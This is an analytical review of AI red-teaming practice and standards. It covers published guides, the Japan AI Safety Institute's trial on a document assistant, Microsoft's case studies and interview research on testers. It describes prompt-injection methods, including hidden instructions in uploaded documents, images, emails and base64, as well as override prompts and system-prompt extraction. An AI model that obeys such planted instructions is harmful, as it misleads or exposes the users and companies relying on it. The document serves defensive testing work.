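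The six exercises had little in common. Some teams were made up of hand-picked experts, others of crowdworkers or conference visitors, and others of language models. Experts might work on a model for months, sometimes without its safeguards, while crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Some developers ran a single round, and others used the first round to decide what to examine in the next. None of the reports gave the full cost, so it is hard for an outside organisation to know whether it could afford a similar exercise.

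All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a cancelled release. Developers often didn't explain what they had changed afterwards or how well the changes worked, so readers couldn't tell whether the problems remained. The sample may leave out cancelled releases, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for published reports, and a company that abandoned a model after a bad test might never publish one.

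The research papers varied just as much. Feffer and colleagues sorted them by method:

| Method | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People write and judge the prompts | 20 | Ganguli's crowdworkers |
| People work with AI that writes prompts or judges replies | 42 | Perez's half a million questions |
| Software modifies a prompt until it works | 14 | One model repeatedly attacking another |
| Attack on a specific weak point | 28 | Poisoned training data, or languages the model handles badly |

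Feffer and colleagues also sorted the 104 papers by whether people agree that the output in question is harmful. In 69, the risk was one on which reasonable people differ, such as hate speech or violent images. Only 19 dealt solely with what Feffer and colleagues call "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data or writing insecure code, which they consider unacceptable in any context. They conclude that researchers pay too much attention to disputed harms, and that training models to avoid these harms can make them refuse harmless requests.

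The imbalance is real, but the line between the two categories is less clear than they suggest. A computer security teacher may want a model to write insecure code for students to repair, and a company may want fake phishing emails to train its staff. A standard would work better if it had testers state the context in which an output is harmful, instead of relying on a list of outputs that are always unacceptable.

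Researchers also made different assumptions about the adversary. Perez and colleagues assumed someone who can only send prompts, while others assumed someone who can poison the training data or run a copy of the model without its safety training. A model could look safe against the first adversary and very unsafe against the last, and researchers would call both tests red teaming.

Feffer and colleagues therefore argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI comes close to "security theater", visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They became more convinced of this after reading the comments to NIST, and concluded that public talk of red teaming did more to calm regulators than to offer them a concrete solution.

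Feffer and colleagues criticise how companies and governments use the term, but they don't claim that the testing is useless. In each of the six cases, the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed. Feffer and colleagues also accept that companies may do better work in private than they disclose. But regulators can't credit work they don't see, and the executive order's definition gave them little basis for demanding more.

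Their alternative is the question bank that underlies the five matters any standard has to settle. Before the exercise, the organisers should say why they chose one vulnerability over others, how much risk they would accept, and whether someone else could reproduce the exercise. The questions about the exercise itself cover the testers' instructions, access to the model and incentives, and whether their resources match those of a real adversary. Afterwards, the developer has to say who will make the repairs, how it will check that they work, and who can hold it to account.

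The developer of the example model would find the question about resources awkward if it had given its testers only 50 minutes each, since a criminal with a subscription can keep trying for months. Its answers to the questions about repairs would show whether it had listed its findings and then released the model unchanged.

Feffer and colleagues offer the question bank as a starting point and leave its evaluation to future research. The bank sets no minimum for an acceptable answer, so a developer that reports 50 minutes of testing by volunteers has answered the question about time as completely as one that reports seven months of work by experts.

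## Guides written for generative AI, 2024–2026

Feffer and colleagues gave organisers questions to answer but no procedure for running an exercise. Between 2024 and 2026, government bodies and security organisations wrote more practical guides for systems that use generative AI, all of which are voluntary.

### From a list of risks to step-by-step instructions

In July 2024, NIST released AI 600-1, a supplement to its general framework for managing AI risk. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including help with chemical weapons, false statements and leaks of personal data, and suggests actions for governing, mapping, measuring and managing them. Red teaming is a small part of the document. NIST describes red teams made up of experts, members of the public, both, or people working with AI, and warns that the quality of the results depends on who is on the team. An organisation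 could use the 12 risks to check whether its red team has overlooked a kind of harm, but it would have to plan the exercise itself.

The Japan AI Safety Institute first published a full red teaming procedure in September 2024, then revised it to include what it had learned from red-teaming a real document assistant. The revised *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is mainly for companies that develop or provide systems containing a language model. It has 15 steps: five for planning, five for the attack, and five for reporting and repairs. Version 1.10, from March 2025, was still the latest on the Institute's website in August 2026.

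OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide (January 2025) divides the target into four layers: the model, the implementation around it (such as filters), the infrastructure, and the behaviour of the running system. When announcing the guide, OWASP cited toxic and biased replies as examples of model weaknesses and data exposure as an example of a system weakness.

Later in 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a guide to red-teaming agents, written with OWASP's AI Exchange project. The guide covers 12 categories of threat, including hijacked permissions, tampering with an agent's memory, and attacks that spread from one agent to another. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a web guide from the AI Exchange, recommends the Alliance's guide as the main method for testing agents and suggests further exercises.

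In one of these exercises, testers bypass the model and send forged requests straight to the software that checks an agent's permissions. If the rule against forwarding a user's mail exists only in the model's standing instructions, a forged request to forward mail will succeed, showing the developer that nothing outside the model enforces the rule. Another exercise tests whether the person who approves the agent's actions will let a harmful one through after a long run of routine requests, or when the agent claims the matter is urgent.

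OWASP released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) on 20 October. It covers models, applications and agents, including systems that handle images or sound. The manual has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Most of them would be familiar to anyone who has used PTES. The manual is the newest document on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page, which also offers criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor.

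### A planted instruction, from risk scenario to report

The Japan AI Safety Institute tested an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a company's internal documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model along with the employee's question. Suppose a resentful employee uploads a page about paying suppliers, with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to give every reader a false bank account number. This invented example is close to one of the Institute's scenarios.

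**Steps 1 to 5** are preparation. Management approves a proposal and a budget, and the company hires outside attackers if it lacks the skills. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the team that plans and carries out the attack to be independent of the manager responsible for the system. The team collects diagrams of the system, identifies who supplies each part, and lists existing defences. It also agrees when to halt the test, whom to call if something breaks, and how to respond if a real attack happens during the exercise.

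Step 6 produces a risk scenario describing where a threat could arise and what damage it could do. The attackers describe the method, technical staff judge what it requires and how it would affect the system, and managers and specialists in the business estimate the damage. In an example scoring system from the Japan AI Safety Institute, the team gives feasibility and impact one to three points each and adds them. The company must act on the current system if the total is 5 or 6, can wait until it next replaces the system if the total is 3 or 4, and doesn't need to act if the total is 2.

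The Institute's scenario of a contaminated document database gets two points for feasibility, because the attacker needs permission to add documents and some technical knowledge. It gets three for impact, because false information could mislead staff throughout the company. The total of five makes it a high priority.

**Step 7** turns the risk into attack scenarios. The Institute divides the attack into three parts, which for the false bank account become:

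- Can the employee get the page into the database despite any checks?
- Will the model follow the hidden instruction?
- Will the false account number get past the output filter and reach a reader?

In **Step 8**, the testers carry out the attack. They first try a large library of known attacks on the model alone to find out which kinds work. Automated tools help but often report false successes, so experts check the promising ones by hand. The testers then work backwards from the harm they want to cause, write the page, and try it on the complete assistant. The Institute tells them to decide beforehand what counts as success and how many times to try.

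In its web guide, OWASP tells testers to upload the document by the route an attacker would use, such as a shared drive or a wiki, and to check that the search finds it before testing whether the model obeys it. Suppose the search finds the document for 40 of 100 questions about paying suppliers, the model obeys it in ten of those cases, and a filter stops one of the ten. The attack then succeeds on nine questions in 100. A tester who pasted the document straight into the model's input might have reported a 25% success rate, and wouldn't have learned that better control over the search could prevent most of the damage.

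**Steps 9 and 10** cover record-keeping and cleanup. Testers log every attack, delete their temporary accounts and restore any defences they switched off. In this example, they would also delete the page about suppliers. OWASP recommends checking that a deleted document is also gone from the search index and any temporary copies, because the assistant might otherwise still find it.

In **steps 11 to 15**, the attackers first report the exact text they used, the replies, why they judged the attack successful, and whether the system's operators noticed it. The manager responsible for the assistant then writes the final report, which adds the likely damage to the business and possible repairs. Management approves an improvement plan, the red team disbands, and the company later checks that the repairs work, repeating the red teaming if necessary.

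The final report is the weakest part of this arrangement. The Institute protects the attackers' independence but lets the manager of the system they attacked decide how serious their findings are. In the EU's bank tests, the supervisor receives the testers' own report. A company that follows the Japanese guide could reduce the problem by sending management the attackers' report along with the final one.

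### What the Japanese trial found

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025) includes a sample final report on the document assistant. The testers tried about 10,000 prompts on the model alone. They developed seven risk scenarios into 21 attack scenarios and dropped the three that concerned mismatched access rights. They then ran 100 attack procedures on the complete system. Six succeeded, and a seventh may have.

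| Kind of procedure | Run | Succeeded or possibly succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Written in advance | 61 | 4 |
| Modified or extended during the test | 12 | 1 |
| Newly invented during the test | 27 | 2 |

The seven attacks revealed three weaknesses. Users could override the assistant's standing instructions, find confidential documents that should not have been in the database, and possibly get the assistant to reveal its instructions. Only a newly invented procedure exposed the third weakness, so testers who followed their script exactly would have missed it. This modestly supports the Institute's advice to treat prepared attacks as a starting point.

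The trial is less informative about planted instructions. The testers had placed a contaminated document in the database, but all seven listed attacks were typed prompts. The only one listed under the contaminated-database scenario asked the assistant to summarise a document, list related documents and show how confidential each was. The sample is therefore a good model for the paperwork, but it doesn't show an attacker hijacking the assistant through a document.

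It also shows how much the scores depend on judgement. The report gives the override weakness one point for feasibility, which is supposed to mean that an attacker needs advanced expertise or special access. Yet the successful prompt simply told the assistant, in ordinary Japanese, that its current output format was wrong and that it should print a given sentence. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's own planning table, basic prompt attacks of this kind have medium to high feasibility. With three points for impact, the total would then be 5 or 6 instead of 4, and the company could no longer wait for the next replacement. (The report also gives one of the risks from this weakness a total of 4 when its two ratings add up to 3, though this doesn't change the priority.)

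### What comes from the older manuals

The Japan AI Safety Institute describes AI red teaming as an extension of conventional security testing and recommends SP 800-115 as a reference. Much of its guide follows older security testing manuals, which also cover authorisation, contracts, the choice of test environment, emergency contacts, logs, cleanup, reports and retesting. A company that already runs penetration tests could use its existing forms, with small changes, for about two-thirds of the guide's 15 steps.

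The new material is mostly in Steps 6 to 8. Conventional testers look mainly for ways to break into a system, but the Institute also wants scenarios for toxic output, misinformation, unfairness and high-risk or unintended use. Some of these involve no attacker, such as when a user accidentally comes across harmful information. These scenarios also require people with different expertise, and for a medical assistant the Institute suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know health law.

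Repeated attempts are another addition to SP 800-115's method. The Institute tells testers to choose a number of repetitions but doesn't suggest one, and its sample report lists successes but not success rates. OWASP, however, wants every finding to include how often testers could reproduce it. It also treats untested areas as findings, much as ISECOM did in 2010.

OWASP also has a sensible rule for severity. Testers consider how much harm a successful attack does in its context, and how easily the user could have found the same information elsewhere. The system fails the test if that harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. When attackers can type directly into the system, OWASP tells testers to assume the attackers know the published attacks, and warns against dismissing a catastrophic result because it was rare in testing. This rule would handle the novel-writing jailbreak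 much better than CVSS, although two companies could still disagree about what is acceptable.

### CISA's case against a separate discipline

In November 2024, Spring and Bawa argued on behalf of CISA that AI red teaming belongs in the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that software engineers have practised for more than four decades. Verification checks whether software meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its purpose. Spring and Bawa want AI specialists to develop new tools and benchmarks within this framework. Organisations could then avoid the time and expense of running two parallel testing programmes.

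Spring and Bawa see AI testing as the same kind of work as designing a car's automatic brakes, which is one of their examples. The designers have to consider slippery roads, unexpected pedestrians and drivers who follow too closely, estimate how likely these are, and add a safety margin.

This is convincing for the document assistant, which has known users, a known set of documents and one job. Some of its most serious flaws may also be conventional software flaws. OWASP points out that the software that reads uploaded files or connects an agent to its tools can have the same faults as any web application, and that testing only with prompts won't find them.

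The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model, because validation requires a defined purpose. Brakes have to stop a car, but the example model has to tutor a child, answer an insurer's customers and write code, and its developer doesn't know what else customers will use it for. A team can test whether the model is fit for each job once somebody has defined that job, but it can't validate the model for every possible job in advance.

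Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem as evidence that ordinary software is unpredictable too. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. But engineers can prove useful things about particular programs, for example that a payment program always checks the balance before it sends money. Large language models still lack such proofs, so the theorem makes the two kinds of software seem more alike than they are.

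The guides also differ on who can do red teaming. Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, which would exclude much of what developers call red teaming. The Japan AI Safety Institute accepts a company's own staff if they are independent of the system's manager.

### The guides on the five questions

| | NIST AI 600-1 | Japan AI Safety Institute | OWASP | Cloud Security Alliance |
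|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is under test? | Models, applications and their wider effects | A complete system that contains a language model | Everything from the model to the running system | An agent with its tools, memory and permissions |
| Who is the adversary? | Not always an attacker; the 12 risks include accidents | Outsiders and insiders, chosen for each scenario | People who type attacks or plant them in data | Anyone who can influence the agent, including other agents |
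| When is it enough? | The organisation sets its own thresholds for release | The team sets the number of attempts, within its budget and schedule | The team sets minimum coverage in advance and reports the gaps | The guide gives 12 categories to cover |
| What is a finding? | A flaw such as false or harmful output | A successful attack, with an example score from 2 to 6 | Harm that is unacceptable given its likelihood, with a success rate | A weakness in one of the categories |
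| What happens afterwards? | The organisation analyses the results before using them in decisions | Two reports, an improvement plan and a follow-up | Repair, retest and repeat regularly | A report with suggested repairs |

The guides give the most detail about what to attack and the least about when to stop testing. A developer could follow the Japanese guide equally well by trying each attack three times or 3,000 times. Most of this advice is what ISO/IEC would call recommendations, and an outsider would struggle to verify whether a company had followed it.

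### Planning tests before the products exist

Steps 3 and 6 of the Japanese method require information that the developer of the example model only partly has. The developer can diagram its own chat product and email agent, but not the insurer's help desk, because the insurer may not have designed it yet.

In the Japanese trial, the company set a low requirement for fairness because only its own employees would use the assistant, and they would use it to gather information. The employees worked in security, so the company wanted the assistant to explain hacking methods, though not weapons or pornography. The Japan AI Safety Institute's sample report also treats harmful replies as a small practical risk because staff would review any text before a customer saw it.

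An insurer would have to reverse most of these decisions. Its help desk talks directly to the public, unfair answers could break the law, and its customers have no need for hacking instructions. A developer that doesn't know which products its customers will build could rate every requirement high, but then the ratings would no longer help it decide what to test first.

OWASP's documents are also limited because they depend on knowing how the system will be used. In its 2025 announcement, OWASP tells readers to identify the threats most relevant to their use, such as prompt injection for a public chatbot or data leaks for a company with sensitive intellectual property. The second of eight general steps in its web guide is to understand how people will use and deploy the system. The guide also says that tests for prompt injection should use the same prompts, tools and permissions as the finished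 product. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide has the same limit, because an agent has no permissions to attack until somebody grants them.

The lack of a system diagram affects NIST AI 600-1 least, because a developer can go through its 12 risks without one. However, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also starts mapping risks by establishing the context in which a system will be used. The flexibility of AI 600-1 also means that it gives testers the least practical help of these guides.

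The developer can partly address the problem by building and red-teaming sample products, such as a document assistant, a public help desk and a coding agent. It can't cover every possibility this way, because ten optional tools that a customer can switch on or off already allow 1,024 combinations, before counting standing instructions and connected databases.

### Dividing the work between developers and builders

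Builders, the companies that build products on a model, by contrast know their own system but can see little of the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that a company using a commercial model can normally do only black-box tests on it. The company usually doesn't know what the training data contained, so it can't easily check whether the model leaks personal information from that data. The Institute also warns that a well-tested model doesn't make the whole system secure.

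This suggests a division between model-level tests, which the developer should run before release, and system-level tests, which need the finished product.

| What to test | Who should test it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or other severe misuse | Developer | The harm is unacceptable in almost any product, and few builders have the experts |
| Leaked or poisoned training data | Developer | Builders can't inspect the data |
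| Obedience to planted instructions | Both | The developer can measure how often the model obeys, and the builder can find out how an instruction gets in and what it can do |
| Document search, tools and permissions | Builder | These differ from product to product |
| Bad advice in a specialised field | Mainly the builder | The builder knows the users and can hire people from that field |

The developer is also a builder when it sells its own chat product and email agent, so it has to do both kinds of test for those products.

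Testing for planted instructions is the hardest work to divide between the developer and the insurer. The developer might report that the model follows such instructions in 2% of trials, and the insurer might assume that its own checks will catch those cases. But the developer measured that rate with its own documents and tools, and the insurer's may be very different. Unless one of them runs the attack on the finished help desk, neither will know how often it succeeds on the system that the insurer's customers use.

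Builders therefore need information that developers don't always publish. The Institute tells attack planners to collect the results of other organisations' red teaming, and for a commercial model the developer has the most important results. A useful handover would list the exact version tested, the sample products, the languages and tools, the success rate of each kind of attack, and what the developer left out. It would have to omit working recipes for dangerous materials, which the insurer doesn't need.

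Builders also need permission to test. The Institute tells testers to obey the model provider's terms of use and any query limits. If a builder repeated the trial's 10,000 prompts 20 times each to get reliable rates, it would send 200,000 queries, many of which would look like misuse to the staff who monitor accounts. A developer that expects its customers to do some of the testing should give them test accounts with suitable limits and promise not to suspend those accounts for agreed tests.

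Updates can undo all of this work. The Institute recommends red teaming again after changes to the model, its standing instructions or its security measures. The insurer controls the help desk's instructions but not the model, so an update could leave it running a system it has never tested. The developer could prevent this by announcing updates in advance and keeping the old version available while customers retest. It could also require evidence of system-level tests before letting a customer's agent send email, instead of relying on a contract clause.

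## AI and cyber red teaming compared, 2025

Spring and Bawa argued from general principles that AI red teaming belongs within ordinary software testing. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which the US Defense Department funds, looked for evidence in the research literature. Their report, *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, compares 99 papers on red-teaming AI with 69 on red-teaming conventional computer systems. Six of its seven authors also co-wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper by Sinha and colleagues that uses the comparison to argue for merging the two fields.

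### What the 168 papers cover

According to Sinha and colleagues, all 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None described pre-engagement work (agreeing the scope and rules with the system's owner), scanning, vulnerability analysis, or an attack on the conventional software around the model. The cyber papers covered more stages of a test, but none of the 69 described a red team exploiting an AI component.

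*What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary of the SEI report by the AI security company Adversa AI, gives two more counts: 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with attacks typed directly into a prompt, and eight reported responsible disclosure. The company also gives a figure of 85% for jailbreaking, which is hard to reconcile with 93 out of 99, so its numbers are less reliable than those from Sinha and colleagues.

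A count of zero in 99 papers is strong evidence that publications rarely describe a step, but much weaker evidence that red teams rarely perform it. If 3% of AI red teaming papers described scanning, for example, a random sample of 99 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. But researchers write papers to report new attacks, and few journals would publish the contract that preceded an attack. Companies also keep many of their tests confidential. Even when detailed planning is public, a search for research papers could easily miss it, as with the Japan AI Safety Institute's trial on a document assistant, whose planning is described in a guide.

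None of the 168 papers described a team that exploited both an AI component and the software around it. How the reviewers sorted the papers can't explain this, because putting such a paper in either group would have raised one of the two zero counts. The result suggests that the two research communities rarely work together, which fits Sinha and colleagues' observation that they have separate conferences, researchers and resources.

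### The case for merging the fields

Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. Chatbots, self-driving cars and agents consist of models inside layers of conventional software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, isn't imitating a real adversary. Cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and internet-connected devices, and Sinha and colleagues expect that extending its methods to AI would be faster and cheaper than starting again.

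Sinha and colleagues first want AI red teams to base their threat models on intelligence about real attackers and records from the system. Teams would then focus on the attacks with the worst combination of likelihood and damage. For the example model, a fraudster's web page would probably come before a jailbreak that takes a week of computing. Their paper cites complaints that jailbreak researchers chase small gains in attack success rate without asking whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search.

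They also want testers and clients to accept duties to each other. The client states the outcomes and evidence it wants, decides who will handle coordinated disclosure, and keeps the testers informed about it. The testers follow the client's priorities, demonstrate each flaw, and make a fair case for its severity. Both sides then work on the repair.

Sinha and colleagues think AI testers also lack good tools. Testers of conventional systems have Kali Linux and Metasploit, which each collect many attack programs that testers can combine. The AI equivalents are mostly research code that few people maintain, and they leave much of the software around the model untested. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI teams publish their tools, build in logging and safety controls, and make them work with existing security tools.

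Cyber red teams would have to change too. AI systems fail in ways nobody predicted, and their developers often can't explain a failure afterwards. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend randomised tests and methods for finding rare failures. They also want cyber teams to consult psychologists, chemists or virologists when a harm falls outside computer security.

### The case for keeping them apart

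CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* makes the simplest objection, that AI and cyber red teaming assess different things. CSET considers both important, but argues that they need different environments and expertise and that neither can replace the other. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* makes a similar distinction, in which cyber red teaming tests networks, software and infrastructure, while AI red teaming tests a model's behaviour, decisions and outputs. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* calls traditional red teaming inadequate for AI and asks for a broader set of techniques and skills. Sinha and colleagues could accept the need for broader techniques and skills, since they also want cyber teams to learn new techniques.

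Other opponents want separate institutions. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a disclosure centre for AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues also cite Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager as supporters of separate AI bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) with their own rules. According to Sinha and colleagues, Julie Peterson, writing for the security company TrojAI, argued that putting AI red teaming under cybersecurity now would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly.

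Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities of AI and conventional software don't differ in kind, even if the systems themselves do. They repeat that attackers take the easiest route. They add that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that good controls can secure a system built from insecure parts.

This reply works well for the example model's email agent, because a hijacking involves both the model and the mail software. It works less well for a subscriber who wants instructions for a poison, because the easiest route may be a search engine or another company's model, and neither is part of the system under test. It does not apply to a user who becomes more depressed after talking to the chatbot, since that user isn't attacking anything.

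The reply is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Sinha and colleagues list opacity, unpredictable failures and a lack of fixes as what sets AI apart, and they acknowledge that cyber red teams deal mainly with harm to organisations. Their argument about testing also does not settle the argument about institutions, because a joint team could test a product and still send its jailbreaks to a specialist AI centre.

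The institutions may be heading for a compromise. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* announced in July 2026 that experts from its Software Engineering Institute had helped develop an open-source platform for reporting AI flaws and coordinating the response among developers, vendors and government agencies. The platform is specific to AI, as Longpre and colleagues wanted, but people from an established cybersecurity institute helped build it.

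### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team already combines AI and cyber red teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team focused on security in 2021 and has since spent more of its effort on harms such as offensive content and bias.

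The team describes each problem in five parts: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. Suppose a scammer emails a hidden instruction to someone whose AI assistant summarises their mail, and the assistant then displays a malicious link. The scammer is the actor, and the weakness is that the model can't reliably tell the user's data from instructions. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data. Where possible, the team takes method names from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues.

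The actor in this scheme can be an ordinary user rather than an attacker, as in two of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe.

| System | Actor | What the testers did | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images | Malicious user | Put harmful instructions in an image, which the model often obeyed although it usually refused them as text | ATLAS |
| Language model with speech software | Scammer | Built an automated voice scam | ATLAS |
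| Chatbot | Distressed user | Held conversations about bereavement, depression and self-harm | ATLAS |
| Image generator | Average user | Requested 50 images for each prompt, such as one about a secretary and a boss, and labelled the genders | ATLAS |
| Video-processing application | Malicious user | Uploaded a crafted file that exploited outdated software | ATT&CK |

The video case is the best evidence for merging the fields, because the testers found a flaw that they would have missed by only typing prompts. They scanned the application's services and discovered an old version of FFmpeg, a common video program, which an attacker could use to reach the company's internal systems. Microsoft updated the program and isolated it from the network. At least one AI red team therefore does the scanning and conventional exploitation that none of the 99 papers described.

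Another operation needed both AI and cyber red teaming skills. The testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to identify a product's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote the prompts by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that simple techniques often work as well as or better than gradient-based attacks.

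Several of Microsoft's lessons concern where to spend limited time. The team starts from the harm that a product could cause and works backwards to possible attacks, as the Japanese guide also recommends. It also considers what the model can do. Some large models can read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and numbers, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. Testing this on a small model that can't read base64 would probably waste time. The developer of the example model could check the model's abilities to shorten its list of attacks, but it would have to repeat those checks whenever it released a more capable version.

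Microsoft's format is less helpful when there is no attacker. The entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, though someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement isn't trying to evade anything. The gender test was closer to a survey than an attack, so an attacker profile would add nothing to it. If half of 50 images showed a male boss, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, and a red team would need some statistics to interpret the result.

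Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone works to get it. They consider automated judges adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but rely on human experts in fields such as medicine and weapons.

The paper is a company's account of its own work, and the company chose which five cases to publish. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give the total number of flaws or say how many the product teams fixed, so the paper shows that a combined approach can work but not how often.

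### Red teams that had to let the defenders win

Microsoft separates the team that finds problems from the product teams that fix them, but many testers elsewhere have less independence. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Ten worked for technology companies, and most of the others were university researchers. The interviewees' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

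Ren and colleagues describe three pressures on this work. The first, which they call organisational resistance, arises because red teaming usually starts after developers have built the product. Repairs are expensive by then, and managers don't welcome bad news. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

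Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would punish only the worst.

The third pressure, inertia, comes from knowing the defenders too well. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws in places those colleagues have already considered. One manager also told testers not to use attacks already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed them. This contradicts OWASP's advice on published attacks, and it is risky because retraining a model can undo earlier fixes.

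The mutual duties that Sinha and colleagues recommend would help with some of this. A boss who had signed written rules of engagement would find it harder to change the aim of a test on the fifth day. But the client helps write those rules and can still stop the work, so a duty that only the client and the testers know about may be easy to ignore. An outside supervisor, like the one in a bank test, would probably protect these testers better than a contract would.

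Making AI red teaming part of cybersecurity wouldn't remove the conflict between attackers and defenders. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that found red teams often damage trust and morale when they grade the defenders. Power was also very unequal in one government project, where six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

Some of the harm falls on the testers. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to people who looked at violent or sexual material. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A security manual written for people who attack servers is unlikely to cover harm to testers, so Sinha and colleagues are right to make addressing it one of a red team's responsibilities.

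The interviews show that these pressures exist but not how common they are, because the sample was small and recruited partly through participants' contacts. Ren and colleagues also didn't interview conventional security testers for comparison, who may report similar pressures. Their main recommendation, to involve red teams throughout development, also appears in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* by Majumdar and his colleagues.

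### The 2026 review of automated red teaming

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), who work for the Indian technology company Infosys, conclude in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* that automated red teaming is now necessary. They recommend relying mainly on automated tools, keeping human experts for complex or new attacks, and testing the whole deployed system, including its documents, agents and infrastructure. They also recommend combining ATLAS with ATT&CK, so they agree with Sinha and colleagues on the main question.

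The paper's best argument for automation concerns attackers who adapt. It cites a study in which attackers who tailored their methods to each defence got past a broad set of recent defences more than 90% of the time. The developers of those defences had reported near-zero success rates for fixed attacks. A fixed list of prompts is easy to rerun after every update, but it can make a weak defence look excellent.

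The review is less systematic than its title suggests. Its search of Scopus, one of five databases, accepted any open-access computer science abstract in English that contained the word "automated", even if it had nothing to do with red teaming. Srivastava and colleagues kept 4,340 top results from the five databases and presented the yearly totals as growth in research on automated red teaming. Many of the papers mentioned datasets of photographs or handwritten digits, which Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge aren't directly associated with red teaming. Their recommendations are therefore better read as practitioners' opinions, supported by individual studies, than as conclusions drawn from the whole literature.

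Testers also disagree about whether the tools are good enough. Microsoft's team relies heavily on PyRIT, its own open-source program, which generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks and scores replies. In Ren and colleagues' main interviews, 11 of 15 people had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the available tools, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. These views could both be right if only a company of Microsoft's size can build and maintain good tools. In that case, sharing them, as Sinha and colleagues advise, would especially help small developers.

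Languages are another point of disagreement. Srivastava and colleagues warn that safeguards designed mainly for English are weaker in other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Microsoft model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well even though the post-training was only in English. All four languages have plenty of written material for training, so the result may not hold for languages with less.

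A tester can't expect a generative model to give the same reply twice, but an attack's success rate over several hundred attempts should stay within a predictable margin if the model and the judge don't change. Srivastava and colleagues therefore overstate one objection to borrowing from cybersecurity, that repeatable testing contradicts the way generative models work because the same attack may have a different success rate each time.

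### Which parts of the dispute are settled

The evidence favours testing a model and its software together if somebody might attack the product. Microsoft's testers found serious flaws in conventional components and in the connections between those components and the model. The example model's email agent has both such components and such connections. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Microsoft's team compared a joint team with two specialist teams that share their findings, so the evidence doesn't show how large the benefit is.

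Experts still disagree about whether AI red teaming needs its own institutions. Much of the disagreement is about names, since a cyber red team that hired psychologists and virologists and learned to measure failure rates would look much like the discipline that advocates of separate institutions want. The choice has practical consequences where existing rules don't fit AI, as with CVSS scores for jailbreaks.

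The evidence is least useful for harms that involve no attacker. Cyber red teams choose their targets using intelligence about who would attack and why, and there is no equivalent intelligence about a grieving user or a pupil who relies too heavily on an AI homework tutor. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) ask who gets to define problematic behaviour, and want the public to help evaluate harms in ways that go beyond testing finished systems.

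A developer could still use cyber red teaming's written scope, logs and retests to examine how the example model treats a grieving user. The developer would need to replace the attacker profile with a realistic description of the user and examples of acceptable and harmful replies. Microsoft's team was drafting such guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine when it published its lessons.

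## Measuring and comparing red-team results, 2025–2026

A red team that gets one harmful reply has shown that the model can produce it. Developers also use red teaming to support broader claims, for example that a new model is safer than the last one. They often cite an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. A standard could set a limit on that rate only if a second team could repeat the test and get roughly the same number. Otherwise a developer that exceeded the limit could keep hiring new teams until one reported a rate within it.

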